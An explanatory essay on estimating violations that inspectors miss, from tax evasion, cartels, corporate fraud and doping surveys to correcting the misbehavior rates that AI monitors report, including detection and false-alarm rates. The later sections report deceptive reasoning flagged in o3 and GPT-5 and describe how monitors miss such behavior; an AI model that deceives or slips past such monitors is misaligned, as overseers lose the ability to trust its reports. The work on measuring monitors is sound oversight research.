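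That figure isn't decisive, because people who hide most of their income rarely have high reported incomes, so a group chosen for reporting a lot will contain few of them. Guyton and colleagues cite the same study as finding that the top 1% had 27% of unreported income when ranked by true income. According to the Australian Financial Review's *What if the 1pc aren’t getting that much richer?* (2024), Slemrod told a journalist he wasn't sure which side was citing him correctly. He said that each side was relying on a different section of his paper, that the paper was out of date, and that the 2021 version of the study by Guyton and colleagues was more accurate.

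Auten and Splinter had criticized that version too, arguing that its methods had an "inherent upward bias". Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021) answered in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* that the criticism did not challenge their basic argument that random audits alone can't measure evasion at the top. The 2023 version nevertheless presents results for several ways of distributing the undetected income, partly in response to the criticism.

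The strongest argument against Auten and Splinter's assumption is that their estimates understate top incomes whether or not DCE captures sophisticated evasion. If DCE misses it, a large amount of income at the top is missing from their totals. If DCE captures it, they assign too much of that income to the bottom 99%, because they distribute it like the simpler evasion that examiners found. Iselin and Reck also point out that Auten and Splinter checked their method against the distribution of detected evasion, which provides no evidence about undetected evasion.

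Iselin and Reck are not neutral, since Reck is also one of Guyton's co-authors, but they criticize both sides. They call it unrealistic to assign no hidden income to people who report losses, as Piketty, Saez and Zucman do, and conclude that the data are not good enough to say with confidence which method is best. They prefer their own middle option because, without better evidence, it seems reasonable that when reported income of one kind becomes more concentrated, unreported income of that kind does too.

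They also report an apparent error unrelated to evasion. Tax rules let businesses deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out, so some of their real income goes untaxed. Auten and Splinter allocate partnerships' portion of this income as if it belonged to sole proprietors, who are much less rich. Iselin and Reck estimate that this lowers the top 1%'s share by about 0.41 points in 2014.

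*Comment on Auten and Splinter (2023)* (Piketty, Saez and Zucman, 2023) argues that Auten and Splinter must assume that unobserved income has become much more equally distributed, because observed income has clearly become more concentrated. By 2024, Piketty and colleagues were claiming that Auten and Splinter's estimates become similar to theirs once the depreciation error and several other assumptions are corrected. Piketty and colleagues were still revising their comment in 2026, and they continue to treat the question as a disagreement about how to distribute income that tax returns don't show.

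Auten and Splinter's assumption is the harder one to defend on the evidence about examiners, who clearly miss more of some kinds of income that go mostly to the rich. How much more is uncertain, and the best way to find out would be to thoroughly audit a random sample of partnerships, including large ones with many layers of ownership. The IRS last ran a random audit program for partnerships in 1982.

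## What other ways are there to estimate violations nobody found?

DCE compares examiners who each worked on different returns, so it can't account for violations that all of them would miss. Other methods add evidence that ordinary audits don't produce. An investigator can check the same cases a second time, use a sudden rise in scrutiny, plant violations and count how many inspectors find, or survey violators anonymously.

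### Two checks on the same cases

Suppose two inspectors independently check the same batch of cases, and neither flags a clean case. Inspector A finds 40 violations and inspector B finds 30, with 12 violations on both lists. Together they found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 violations.

The overlap shows how much each inspector misses. B's list is a sample of the real violations that A had no part in choosing, and A found 12 of those 30, or 40%. If A finds 40% of all violations and found 40, there must be 100:

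total = 40 / (12/30) = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

By the same reasoning, B finds 12/40, or 30%, of the violations. Both inspectors should miss 60% × 70% = 42% of them, which are the 42 that neither found.

Ecologists call this capture–recapture and use it to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked. Unlike DCE, the method estimates the absolute detection rate without assuming the shape of a curve. But it requires checking the same cases twice, which the IRS can't do with audits (the 1976 document match came closest).

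The estimate can be imprecise when the overlap is small. In this example, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 63 to 137 violations. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because B is unlikely to flag the same clean cases as A. If 10 of A's 40 flags were wrong, the correct estimate would be 30 × 30 / 12 = 75.

A more serious problem arises when the inspectors tend to miss the same violations. Suppose there are really 150 violations, of which 50 are easy to find and 100 are hard:

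| | Easy violations (50) | Hard violations (100) | Total (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds | 60%, or 30 | 10%, or 10 | 40 |
| B finds | 50%, or 25 | 5%, or 5 | 30 |
| Both find, on average | 15 | 0.5 | 15.5 |

The formula now gives 40 × 30 / 15.5 = 77, about half the true number. The inspectors overlapped more than expected because both found mostly easy violations, even though they shared no information. The extra overlap made each inspector's detection rate look higher than it was. Estimating easy and hard violations separately would solve the problem in theory, but the expected overlap in the hard group is only half a case, too small for a reliable estimate. Violations that no inspector can find never enter the calculation.

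The estimate will instead be too high if A specializes in payroll and B in cash sales, because their lists will overlap less than they would by chance.

### Two checks and two populations

Hui and Walter (1980) developed a way to account for false alarms when there is no perfect test to compare against. They designed it for medical tests, but the mathematics applies to any two checks.

With one population, there are five unknowns: the violation rate, and a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each check. The results provide only three independent numbers, the shares of cases that both checks flag, that only A flags and that only B flags. A second population with a different violation rate adds one unknown and three numbers, which makes six of each, just enough to solve for the unknowns.

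In this made-up example, check A finds 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of clean returns. Check B finds 60% and wrongly flags 5%.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns checked | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Both checks flag | 390 | 105 |
| Only A flags | 370 | 235 |
| Only B flags | 150 | 105 |
| Neither flags | 1,090 | 1,555 |
| Capture–recapture estimate of violations | 1,052 | 680 |
| Actual violations | 800 | 200 |

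Simple capture–recapture more than triples the number of violations in region 2, where most returns are clean and false alarms are therefore common. Solving the six equations recovers the correct 800 and 200, along with the accuracy of both checks. (The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which the checks flag clean returns more often than bad ones, which an investigator can normally rule out.)

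The model assumes that each check is equally accurate in both regions, and that A and B make their mistakes independently. It would fail if people in region 1 cheated more and also hid it better. The six numbers are just enough to estimate the six unknowns, so none are left over to test these assumptions. The model also can't correct for shared blind spots. If neither check can distinguish half of the violations from clean returns, the model counts that half as clean.

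### Cartels that get caught twice

A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to fix prices or otherwise avoid competing. *A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2011) treats each year of European Commission enforcement as a new round of trapping to estimate how often the Commission catches cartels. The Commission caught 492 firms in 110 cases between 1984 and 2005, and 94 of those firms were repeat offenders.

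Firms start and stop colluding, so the simple formula doesn't work. Ormosi used a model that begins with each firm's first capture and estimates two probabilities for every later year: the chance c that the Commission catches the firm, and the chance s that the firm "survives", meaning that it could still be caught in the future. Suppose the Commission caught a firm in year 1 and year 3 but not in years 2 and 4. The firm must have survived until year 3, and then either dropped out or escaped capture in year 4. The likelihood of this history is

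s × (1 − c) × s × c × [(1 − s) + s × (1 − c)]

If s is 80% and c is 20%, this comes to 8.6%. A computer looks for the values of s and c that make the histories of all the firms most probable, as in DCE. Most of the information about c comes from firms that the Commission caught both before and after a given year. If there are 60 such firms and the Commission also caught 9 of them that year, the chance of capture that year was about 15%.

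Ormosi's estimates of c were below 20% in all but three years, and often below 10%. Only 29% of firms survived the year after a capture, compared with 88% in later years. Some of the others presumably stopped colluding or went out of business, but some may have learned to hide their collusion better, and the model does not separate these groups. For a later version, Ormosi extended the data to 2009 and 588 firms.

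Ormosi argues that the estimates are an upper limit for all colluding firms, because the model covers only firms that the Commission caught at least once, and the others are probably harder to catch. However, his summary that less than a fifth of cartels are discovered is misleading, because c is the chance of capture in one year. A firm that colludes for six years and faces a 15% risk each year has a 62% chance of being caught at some point.

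The Commission's cases aren't independent either, since one raid can expose several firms or cartels. Ormosi widened his margins of error to allow for this, but the firms that never appear in the data matter more for the estimates themselves.

### A sudden rise in scrutiny

Late in 2001, the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, which also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large US public companies, and all of them had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to check the books carefully, as did journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls).

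Economists used this event to estimate how much corporate fraud normally goes undetected. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that came to light by the end of 2003 and had started before the end of November 2001, too early for companies to have avoided it in response to the extra scrutiny.

The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of their fraud. For example, if investigators found fraud at 9% of the former Andersen clients and only 3% of the other companies, the true rate in both groups would be 9%, and the normal detection rate would be 3/9, or 33%.

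The estimated detection rate was 29% for securities fraud that auditors uncovered. The economists used three broader measures as well:

| Measure of misconduct | Estimated detection rate | Companies with known misconduct in an average year | True rate, using the measure's own detection rate | True rate, using 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% | 13.5% | 40% | 41% |
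| Securities fraud lawsuits by shareholders | 47% | 3.4% | 7% | 10% |
| Accounting enforcement by the US securities regulator | 52% | 2.6% | 5% | 8% |

Their main conclusion is that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% interval of 7% to 14%. They got this figure by dividing the rate of known lawsuits by 33%, which they had estimated from corrected accounts and auditor-detected fraud. They argued that the 47% is probably too high, because new auditors are good at finding misstated accounts but unlikely to discover, for example, price fixing. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that 33% is right, and using 47% would reduce the estimated fraud rate to 7%.

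The evidence for the first assumption is fairly good. Andersen's clients did not look more fraudulent than other companies on any of eight measures from 1998 to 2000. Investigators also found misconduct at similar rates in both groups from 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded. The similar later rates also suggest that the scrutiny exposed fraud that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only exposed the same cases sooner, there should have been fewer left to find later.

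The second assumption is almost certainly false, because some fraud must have escaped the extra scrutiny. If that scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud, a measured detection rate of 33% would mean a true rate of about 26%. More attention to all companies after Enron would also make the normal detection rate look higher than it is. Both errors make the estimate of fraud too low.

Overcautious auditors could have the opposite effect. A new auditor afraid of becoming the next Andersen might insist on correcting a debatable entry that others would accept. Investors' lawyers might also have been quicker to sue a company with a tainted auditor. The companies settled these lawsuits, so no court decided whether there had been fraud.

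### Planted violations

An investigator can measure the detection rate directly by planting violations and seeing how many the inspectors find. Suppose the investigator secretly adds 50 violations to a batch of cases, and the inspectors find 20 of them (40%) along with 60 real violations. If the inspectors are equally good at finding real violations, the batch contains 60 / 0.40 = 150 of them.

The planted violations serve the same purpose as an ecologist's marked animals, except that the supervisor knows exactly how many there are and where they are. This method doesn't require comparing inspectors or modeling why people break rules. With only 50 planted violations, however, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 26% to 55%, so the number of real violations could be from about 110 to 230.

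The method depends on the planted violations being as hard to find as the real ones. Copies of violations that inspectors caught in the past are probably too easy to find, so they will make the detection rate look too high and the violation rate too low. Violations invented by clever testers may be too hard to find. Inspectors may also behave differently if they realize they are being tested.

The US government tests airport security this way. Undercover investigators try to carry mock explosives and banned weapons past Transportation Security Administration screeners. In 2015, ABC News reported that the screeners had failed to stop them in 67 of 70 attempts. That is a detection rate of about 4%, with a 95% interval of 1% to 12%.

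The test measures how well screeners stop people like the investigators, who knew how screening worked and deliberately tried to defeat it. Some travelers just forget that they have a gun in their bag, so we can't conclude from the test that 23 times as many guns pass through checkpoints as screeners confiscate. To estimate the total number of guns, the investigators would also need to plant some carelessly packed ones.

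Planted violations are harder to use in tax enforcement. An agency could add fake returns to a batch of mail audits, but a field examiner would expect to meet the taxpayer and visit the business.

### Asking the violators

Violators often know what they did even when no inspector does, but few will admit it if the answer could be traced to them. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reviews a study of German elite athletes in which 0.2% admitted to doping when researchers asked directly. Official drug tests caught 0.81%, and an indirect survey method produced an estimate of 6.8%.

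That indirect method belongs to a family called randomized response, in which chance determines which question a person answers. Only the respondent knows which question it was, so a "yes" isn't a confession. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* describes Warner's original design, in which people can secretly roll a die to choose between a statement that they have doped and a statement that they never have. They then say whether the chosen statement is true.

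*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018) used a variant of randomized response to survey 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in South Korea and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) give the wording in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If that person was born between the 1st and 10th of any month, the athlete answered whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they themselves had knowingly doped in the past 12 months.

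About a third of birthdays fall in the first ten days of a month, and about half of the athletes who get the birthday question should say yes. If p is the share of athletes who doped, then

share answering yes = (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × p)

Rearranging gives p = 1.5 × (share answering yes) − 0.25. If nobody had doped, about 17% of athletes would have said yes. The World Championships estimate of 43.6% corresponds to about 46% saying yes. The birthday answers protect anonymity but add random noise, so the margin of error is about 1.5 times as wide as for a direct question to the same number of athletes.

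| | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized-response estimate of doping in the past year | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| 95% interval | 39.4% to 47.9% | 52.4% to 61.8% |
| Drug tests at the event that were positive | 0.5% | 3.6% |

The test results in the table come from the University of Tübingen's announcement of the study. A drug test checks for traces in an athlete's body on a particular day, while the survey covered a whole year, so dividing one figure by the other does not show that tests catch only 1% of dopers at the World Championships. Still, the difference in timing is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The Athlete Biological Passport, which tracks each athlete's blood values over time, suggests that about 14% of athletes dope.

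### The dispute over the doping survey

The researchers tried another anonymous method at the same two events and got very different results. Each athlete saw five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had a 50% chance of being true, so the average count should be 2 if nobody doped and 3 if everyone did. The actual averages were 1.80 and 1.95. Ulrich and colleagues report that the original procedure for estimating doping from these counts therefore gave rates below zero, which is impossible.

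Some athletes must have miscounted or ignored the instructions. Petróczi and colleagues tested several models of this behavior and settled on one in which some respondents choose at random among the lowest answers. With that model, they estimated that 21.2% of athletes at the World Championships had doped and 31.9% had not followed the instructions. They estimated that 10.6% had doped at the Pan-Arab Games. Another model fitted the Pan-Arab answers better but implied that no one there had doped, so they rejected it as unlikely.

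They warned against assuming that the higher estimate must be closer to the truth. Most similar surveys of elite athletes have produced estimates between 0 and 25%. Ulrich and colleagues replied that those surveys were mostly done at regional or national events, where athletes may have less reason to dope.

The strongest evidence in the dispute comes from a control question about dietary supplements, which athletes have little reason to lie about. At the Pan-Arab Games, randomized response gave an estimate of 70.1% for supplement use in the past year, which matches other research on elite athletes. The counting method gave 8.6%, which is hard to believe. Ulrich and colleagues showed that an alternative model, in which people lose track while counting, fits the same answers about as well overall. Under that model, the estimated doping rate is at least 37% at the World Championships and at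 least 40% at the Pan-Arab Games.

Randomized response estimates can also be wrong if athletes answer at random. If every athlete did, half would say yes and the formula would give 50%, which is suspiciously close to both estimates. But random answers alone can't easily explain the gap between the two methods. If the true rate at the World Championships were 21.2%, more than three-quarters of the athletes would have had to answer at random to produce an estimate of 43.6%, and the supplement result suggests that many did not. After testing several kinds of wrong answers, Ulrich and colleagues put the rate at at least 30% at the World Championships and 45% at the Pan-Arab Games. These lower figures are easier to defend than the headline estimates and are still many times higher than the share of positive tests.

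### Estimating the tax gap of large corporations

The IRS uses none of these methods for corporations with at least $10 million in assets. These corporations are too few and too varied for a useful random sample, so the IRS relies on operational audits. The results therefore suffer from selection error.

To correct for this, the IRS uses a branch of statistics called extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in a set of data. City sizes, incomes and many other quantities follow a simple pattern at the top. If you rank them from largest to smallest and plot size against rank on logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line. Risler and colleagues describe how the IRS applies this to corporations with assets of $250 million or more:

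1. Add up the refunds from audits that reduced a corporation's tax, and remove the smallest tax increases until they cancel out the refunds.
2. Rank the remaining increases by size and fit the straight line.
3. Calculate what share of all audits remain after step 1, and apply that share to the whole population of these corporations. This gives the number of large increases that the IRS would expect if it audited everyone.
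4. Extend the line to that number and add up all the amounts on it.

For tax year 2011, the IRS had 2,091 audits from a population of 7,992 corporations, and 41 increases remained after step 1. Applying the same share to the whole population gives 157 increases. On the fitted line, the largest increase is about $1.7 billion, the 41st is $39 million and the 157th is $10 million. All 157 add up to $9.2 billion.

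The audits alone had found $7.1 billion, so the method attributes only about $2.1 billion to the three-quarters of corporations that the IRS did not audit. Scaling up the audit results to all corporations would have given $27 billion. Extending the line downward assumes that the IRS had already audited the worst offenders. The estimate will be too low if some of the largest amounts are at corporations that the IRS didn't audit.

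Audits of these corporations are slow. For tax years 2002 to 2008, examiners took an average of 13.4 years to reach 95% of the additional tax they eventually recommended. The IRS therefore estimated that large corporations reported 93.1% of the tax they owed in 2005 to 2011, and assumed the same rate for later years. That gives a gap of $22.9 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, including corporations with $10 million to $250 million in assets. Two simpler methods based on the same audits gave $24.9 billion and $31.9 billion.

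All three figures leave out the underreporting that examiners missed. If examiners find half of what large corporations underreport, the true gap is about $46 billion. The IRS makes a large correction for missed income on individual returns but none for large corporations, so the official figures may make large corporations look more compliant relative to individuals than they are.

### What each method can and cannot see

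| Method | Violations it can estimate | Violations it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Capture–recapture and the Hui–Walter model | Those that either check could have found | Those that neither check could find |
| A rise in scrutiny | Those that normal checks miss but closer checks expose | Those that survive the closer checks |
| Planted violations | Those that resemble the planted ones | Kinds that nobody thought to plant |
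| Randomized response | Those that people know about and will admit anonymously | Honest mistakes and lies |
| Extreme value method | Those that examiners would find in audits they didn't do | Those that examiners miss |

Anonymous questioning is the only one of these methods that doesn't depend on an inspector being able to find the violation. But it gives the least information about individual cases, and it doesn't work for violations that people don't realize they are committing.

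Agreement between methods is reassuring only if they have different weaknesses. Ormosi notes that earlier researchers estimated a yearly detection rate of at most 13% to 17% for American cartels and about 13% for European ones, close to his own results. They inferred these rates from how long detected cartels had lasted, since frequent detection should leave few long-lived ones. But his estimates and theirs all start from cartels that the authorities caught, so they could agree and still be wrong about cartels that no authority has ever found.

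## How is an AI misbehavior count corrected when the monitor's detection rate is known?

Testing a monitor on episodes whose true status is known, such as planted violations and hand-checked clean episodes, gives its detection rate r and false-alarm rate f. A short formula then uses r and f to convert the share of episodes the monitor flags into an estimate of the true violation rate. The formula comes from medicine. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

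### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Bad episodes make up a share p of the total, and the monitor flags a share r of them. Clean episodes make up the remaining 1 − p, and the monitor flags a share f of those. The observed rate is therefore

a = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Rearranging gives

p = (a − f) / (r − f)

If there are no false alarms, the formula simplifies to a / r. It fails when r equals f, because a monitor that flags clean and bad episodes equally often provides no information about which episodes are bad.

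For example, a monitor with a detection rate of 60% reads 10,000 episodes and flags 120 of them, so a is 1.2%. The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate (f) | Estimated true rate (p) | Bad episodes flagged | Clean episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% | 120 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 1.18% | 71 | 49 |
| 1% | 0.34% | 20 | 100 |
| 1.5% | −0.51% | Impossible | Impossible |

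A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% should flag about 150 episodes even if the AI system never misbehaves. Chance alone would bring the count down to 120 or fewer less than 1% of the time. According to Ausvet's online calculator *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, a negative estimate means that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. For instance, the clean episodes in the monitor's test may have looked more suspicious than those in the evaluation. Reporting the negative estimate as zero would hide this mismatch.

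When misbehavior is rare, the false-alarm rate matters at least as much as the detection rate. In the example, lowering f from 1% to 0.5% raises the estimate from 0.34% to 1.18%. Changing only the detection rate would produce the same increase if r fell from 60% to 18%.

### Why a monitor's precision changes

Precision is the share of flags that are correct:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

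Precision, the share of flagged episodes that are actually bad, depends on the fraction of all episodes that are bad (p), so it isn't a fixed property of the monitor. If the monitor flags 60% of bad episodes (r) and 0.5% of good ones (f), precision is 97% when 20% of episodes are bad, 55% when 1% are bad, and 11% when 0.1% are bad.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect with real data. They studied a detector that scans the price of US stock index futures for sudden jumps, in order to compile a list of economic announcements. Official records show when the announcements really happened, so the researchers could check every item on the list. They ran the detector on three sets of dates:

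| Dates searched | Dates with a real announcement | Items the detector accepted | False items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 126 | 0% |
| First Friday of each month | 82% | 122 | 9.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 10.5% | 596 | 81.7% |

The detector's precision averaged 95.5% on the first two sets but was 18.3% on the third, close to the 17.7% that the precision formula predicted. That prediction used the detection rate, r, for each set of dates, which ranged from about two-thirds to 90%, so the match supports the formula but doesn't show that r stays constant.

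The detector accepted any two-minute price move larger than ten times the typical one-second move. Prices typically drift about eleven times as far in two minutes as in one second, so the rule accepted 36% of quiet periods. Testing the detector on Federal Reserve meetings could not have exposed this, because every one of those dates had a real announcement and no false alarm was possible. Similarly, a monitor tested mostly on bad episodes may have a high precision that is a poor guide to its performance in ordinary use.

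Precision can replace f in the correction. The share of episodes that the monitor correctly flags is both a × precision and p × r, so

p = a × precision / r

AEI, a US think tank, reported figures from OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation. A monitor that reads the models' reasoning had a precision of 81% and a detection rate of 84%. OpenAI found deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of responses from an earlier model, o3, and 2.1% from GPT-5's reasoning version. If these are the shares the monitor flagged, the corrected rates are almost the same, at 4.6% and 2.0%.

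But GPT-5 was deceptive less often than o3, so the monitor's precision should be lower for it. If the 81% precision was measured on o3's responses, the false-alarm rate is about 1%, and GPT-5's corrected rate is 1.4%. GPT-5's deception rate would then be 70% lower than o3's, compared with 56% lower in the uncorrected figures. The correct estimate depends on which responses OpenAI used to measure precision.

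For some kinds of misbehavior, the reported rate is so low that false alarms could account for all of it. OpenAI estimates that about 0.047% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs violate its harassment policy. A grader that wrongly flagged one clean output in 2,000 would produce about the same rate for a model that never broke the policy. Graders do make such mistakes. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's score of 0.868 on a test for hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

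*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label a daily random sample of what its users see. The company adjusts the model's instructions to minimize false alarms while keeping detection above a set level. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but applies the Rogan–Gladen formula when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. Staff treat a sudden rise as suspect until the model has relabeled the same items and experts have checked the ones that affect the estimate most.

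### The margin of error

In practice, r and f are themselves estimates from a limited number of episodes that people have labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that includes this uncertainty. In the notation used here, it is

variance of p = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

Here n is the number of episodes the monitor read, m₀ is the number of labeled clean episodes, and m₁ is the number of labeled bad ones. The first term accounts for random variation in which episodes the monitor read, and the other two account for uncertainty in f and r. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

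For the example with f at 0.5% and an estimate of 1.18%, the margins are:

| Episodes read | Labeled bad episodes | Labeled clean episodes | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | ±0.83 points |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 | ±0.75 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±0.81 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | ±0.47 points |
| 10,000 | r and f known exactly | r and f known exactly | ±0.36 points |

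In the first row, about three-quarters of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, which is estimated from only 5 false alarms among 1,000 clean episodes. Running the monitor on a hundred times as many episodes barely reduces the variance. For a fixed number of labels in this example, the variance is smallest with about twelve clean episodes for each bad one. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot set first and using its results to decide how to split the remaining labels between clean and bad episodes.

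These simple margins are unreliable when counts are small, so Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval, which adds one success and one failure to each labeled set and shifts the center slightly. For the first row, the adjusted interval runs from 0.17% to 1.95%, instead of 0.34% to 2.01%. In their simulations, it contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval based on the raw count almost never did.

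Other researchers use the bootstrap: they repeatedly resample their data with replacement and recalculate the estimate each time to see how much it varies. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian tendencies in language models, resamples the labeled data as well as the test results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does something similar for a language model that judged whether two peer reviewers had made similar points. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so f was about 3%, but with so few errors the 95% interval runs from 1% to 9%.

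A weak monitor makes the corrected estimate less reliable, because the formula divides by r − f. If r − f is 0.1, any error in a or f becomes ten times as large in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar case, in which one language model graded another's answers to biology questions and r − f was only 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. Because that interval includes zero, the grader may have been no better than chance, and no correction based on it would have been meaningful.

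Small labeled sets have caused trouble in published evaluations too:

- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the items that language models recommend exist in the catalog. For a film dataset, one of the judge's error rates rested on 3 labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.
- *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labeled answers for each of two experimental conditions. The correction shrank the difference between them from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval that included zero.
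- *Lumen-bench* (2026) tests the safety of models that can use tools. One author labeled 83 responses, and the researchers used the labels to adjust a judge's verdicts on 16,822. The harmful share fell from 94.8% to 82.5%, with an interval from 69.4% to 92.9%.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

If people have to label episodes anyway, they could label a random sample and skip the monitor. Lee and colleagues derived a condition for when this is better. At a true rate of 1%, their condition implies that a monitor must correctly classify just over 99% of bad episodes and just over 99% of clean ones before correcting its flags beats hand-labeling the same number of random episodes. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI responses. Outcomes there are much more evenly split, and none of the judges was accurate enough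 to meet the condition at that split. One judge met it on an easier benchmark.

Prediction-powered inference combines human labels on a random sample of episodes with monitor labels on all of them. The method calculates the monitor's rate minus the human rate on the sample, then subtracts that difference from the monitor's rate on the other episodes. It doesn't require separate estimates of r and f.

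Suppose people label 1,000 of 10,000 episodes and find 14 bad ones, while the monitor flags 15 of the same 1,000. The monitor overcounts by 0.1 percentage points in this sample. If it flags 1.2% of the other 9,000, subtracting the overcount gives an estimated rate of 1.1%.

A refined version, called PPI++, starts from the human rate of 1.4% and adjusts it according to how the monitor's rate in the sample differs from its rate elsewhere:

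p = human rate in sample + λ × (monitor's rate elsewhere − monitor's rate in sample)

The weight λ is usually between 0, which ignores the monitor, and 1, which gives the simple version. Analysts choose the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. Here that value is about 0.53, so the estimate is 1.4% + 0.53 × (1.2% − 1.5%) = 1.24%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with a large random labeled sample, the simple version always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight does at least as well as either. Their formulas give these margins for the running example (r = 60%, f = 0.5%, p = 1.18%), with 1,000 random human labels and 9,000 other episodes:

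| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.99 points |
| Human labels alone | ±0.67 points |
| Simple prediction-powered inference | ±0.65 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.55 points |

In this case, the monitor's 9,000 labels are about as useful as 450 extra human labels. That is a modest gain, but it may justify the cost of running the monitor.

The gain can also disappear. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using about 40 to 50 human labels for each pair of models. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. By the standard formula, the human labels alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges in this test seem to have added little or nothing. Using the judges without correction was worse, because in three of the six tests the interval never contained the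 true value.

Rogan–Gladen works even when the labeled set has a far larger share of bad episodes than normal use does, as long as r and f are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference needs labeled episodes that represent the ones under evaluation, including the share that are bad. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, Rogan–Gladen stayed accurate when the true rate in the labeled set differed from the rate under evaluation, while prediction-powered inference became biased.

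Measuring r and f once and reusing them for every model can give wrong corrections, because the rates can differ between models. Suppose two models both misbehave in 1.18% of episodes, but the monitor's false-alarm rate is 0.5% for the first and 1% for the second. The monitor will flag 1.2% and 1.7% of their episodes. Correcting both with the first model's f gives 1.2% and 2.0%, so the second model wrongly appears much worse. Fiedler found a real comparison of two models in which this kind of reuse led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better.

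### Testing whether a rate is below a limit

A company may only need to know whether the misbehavior rate is below an acceptable limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts this limit on the true rate into a limit on the flagged rate. A monitor with detection rate r and false-positive rate f is expected to flag a share f + (r − f) × L of cases when the true rate is exactly L, the highest acceptable rate.

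If the monitor's detection rate r is 60%, its false positive rate f is 0.5% and the limit is 2%, a model exactly at the limit would have 1.69% of its episodes flagged, or 169 in 10,000. The test then lowers the threshold to allow for chance and for the uncertainty in r and f. With 100 labeled bad episodes and 1,000 clean ones, the model passes if the monitor flags fewer than about 124 episodes, so the model in the example narrowly passes with 120. If r and f were known exactly, the threshold would be about 147, so a company with few labels may fail a model whose true rate is below the limit. The test keeps the risk of passing a model whose true rate is at or above the limit to about 5%.

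### When the monitor flags nothing

If the monitor flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative whatever the detection rate. The number of episodes can still provide an upper bound. The monitor flags each episode with a probability of at least p × r, so the chance of no flags in n episodes is at most (1 − p × r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately

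p = 3 / (n × r)

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. When r is 100%, this is the statisticians' "rule of three". For 10,000 episodes without a flag, the bounds are:

| Detection rate (r) | Upper bound on the true rate (p) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% |
| 60% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 3% |
| Unknown | None |

Uncertainty about the detection rate r weakens the upper bound. If the monitor caught 20 of 100 planted violations, r could plausibly be as low as 13%, which raises the bound from 0.15% to 0.23%. False alarms don't weaken the bound, because they can only add flags.

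Zhang and colleagues had no usable detection rate for the coffee-ordering agent they studied. Their test conversations covered 34 kinds of scenario in English and Mandarin. In one batch, the gate had caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that reviewers identified, or 22% (interval 6% to 55%). Across several batches, the share was about 18%.

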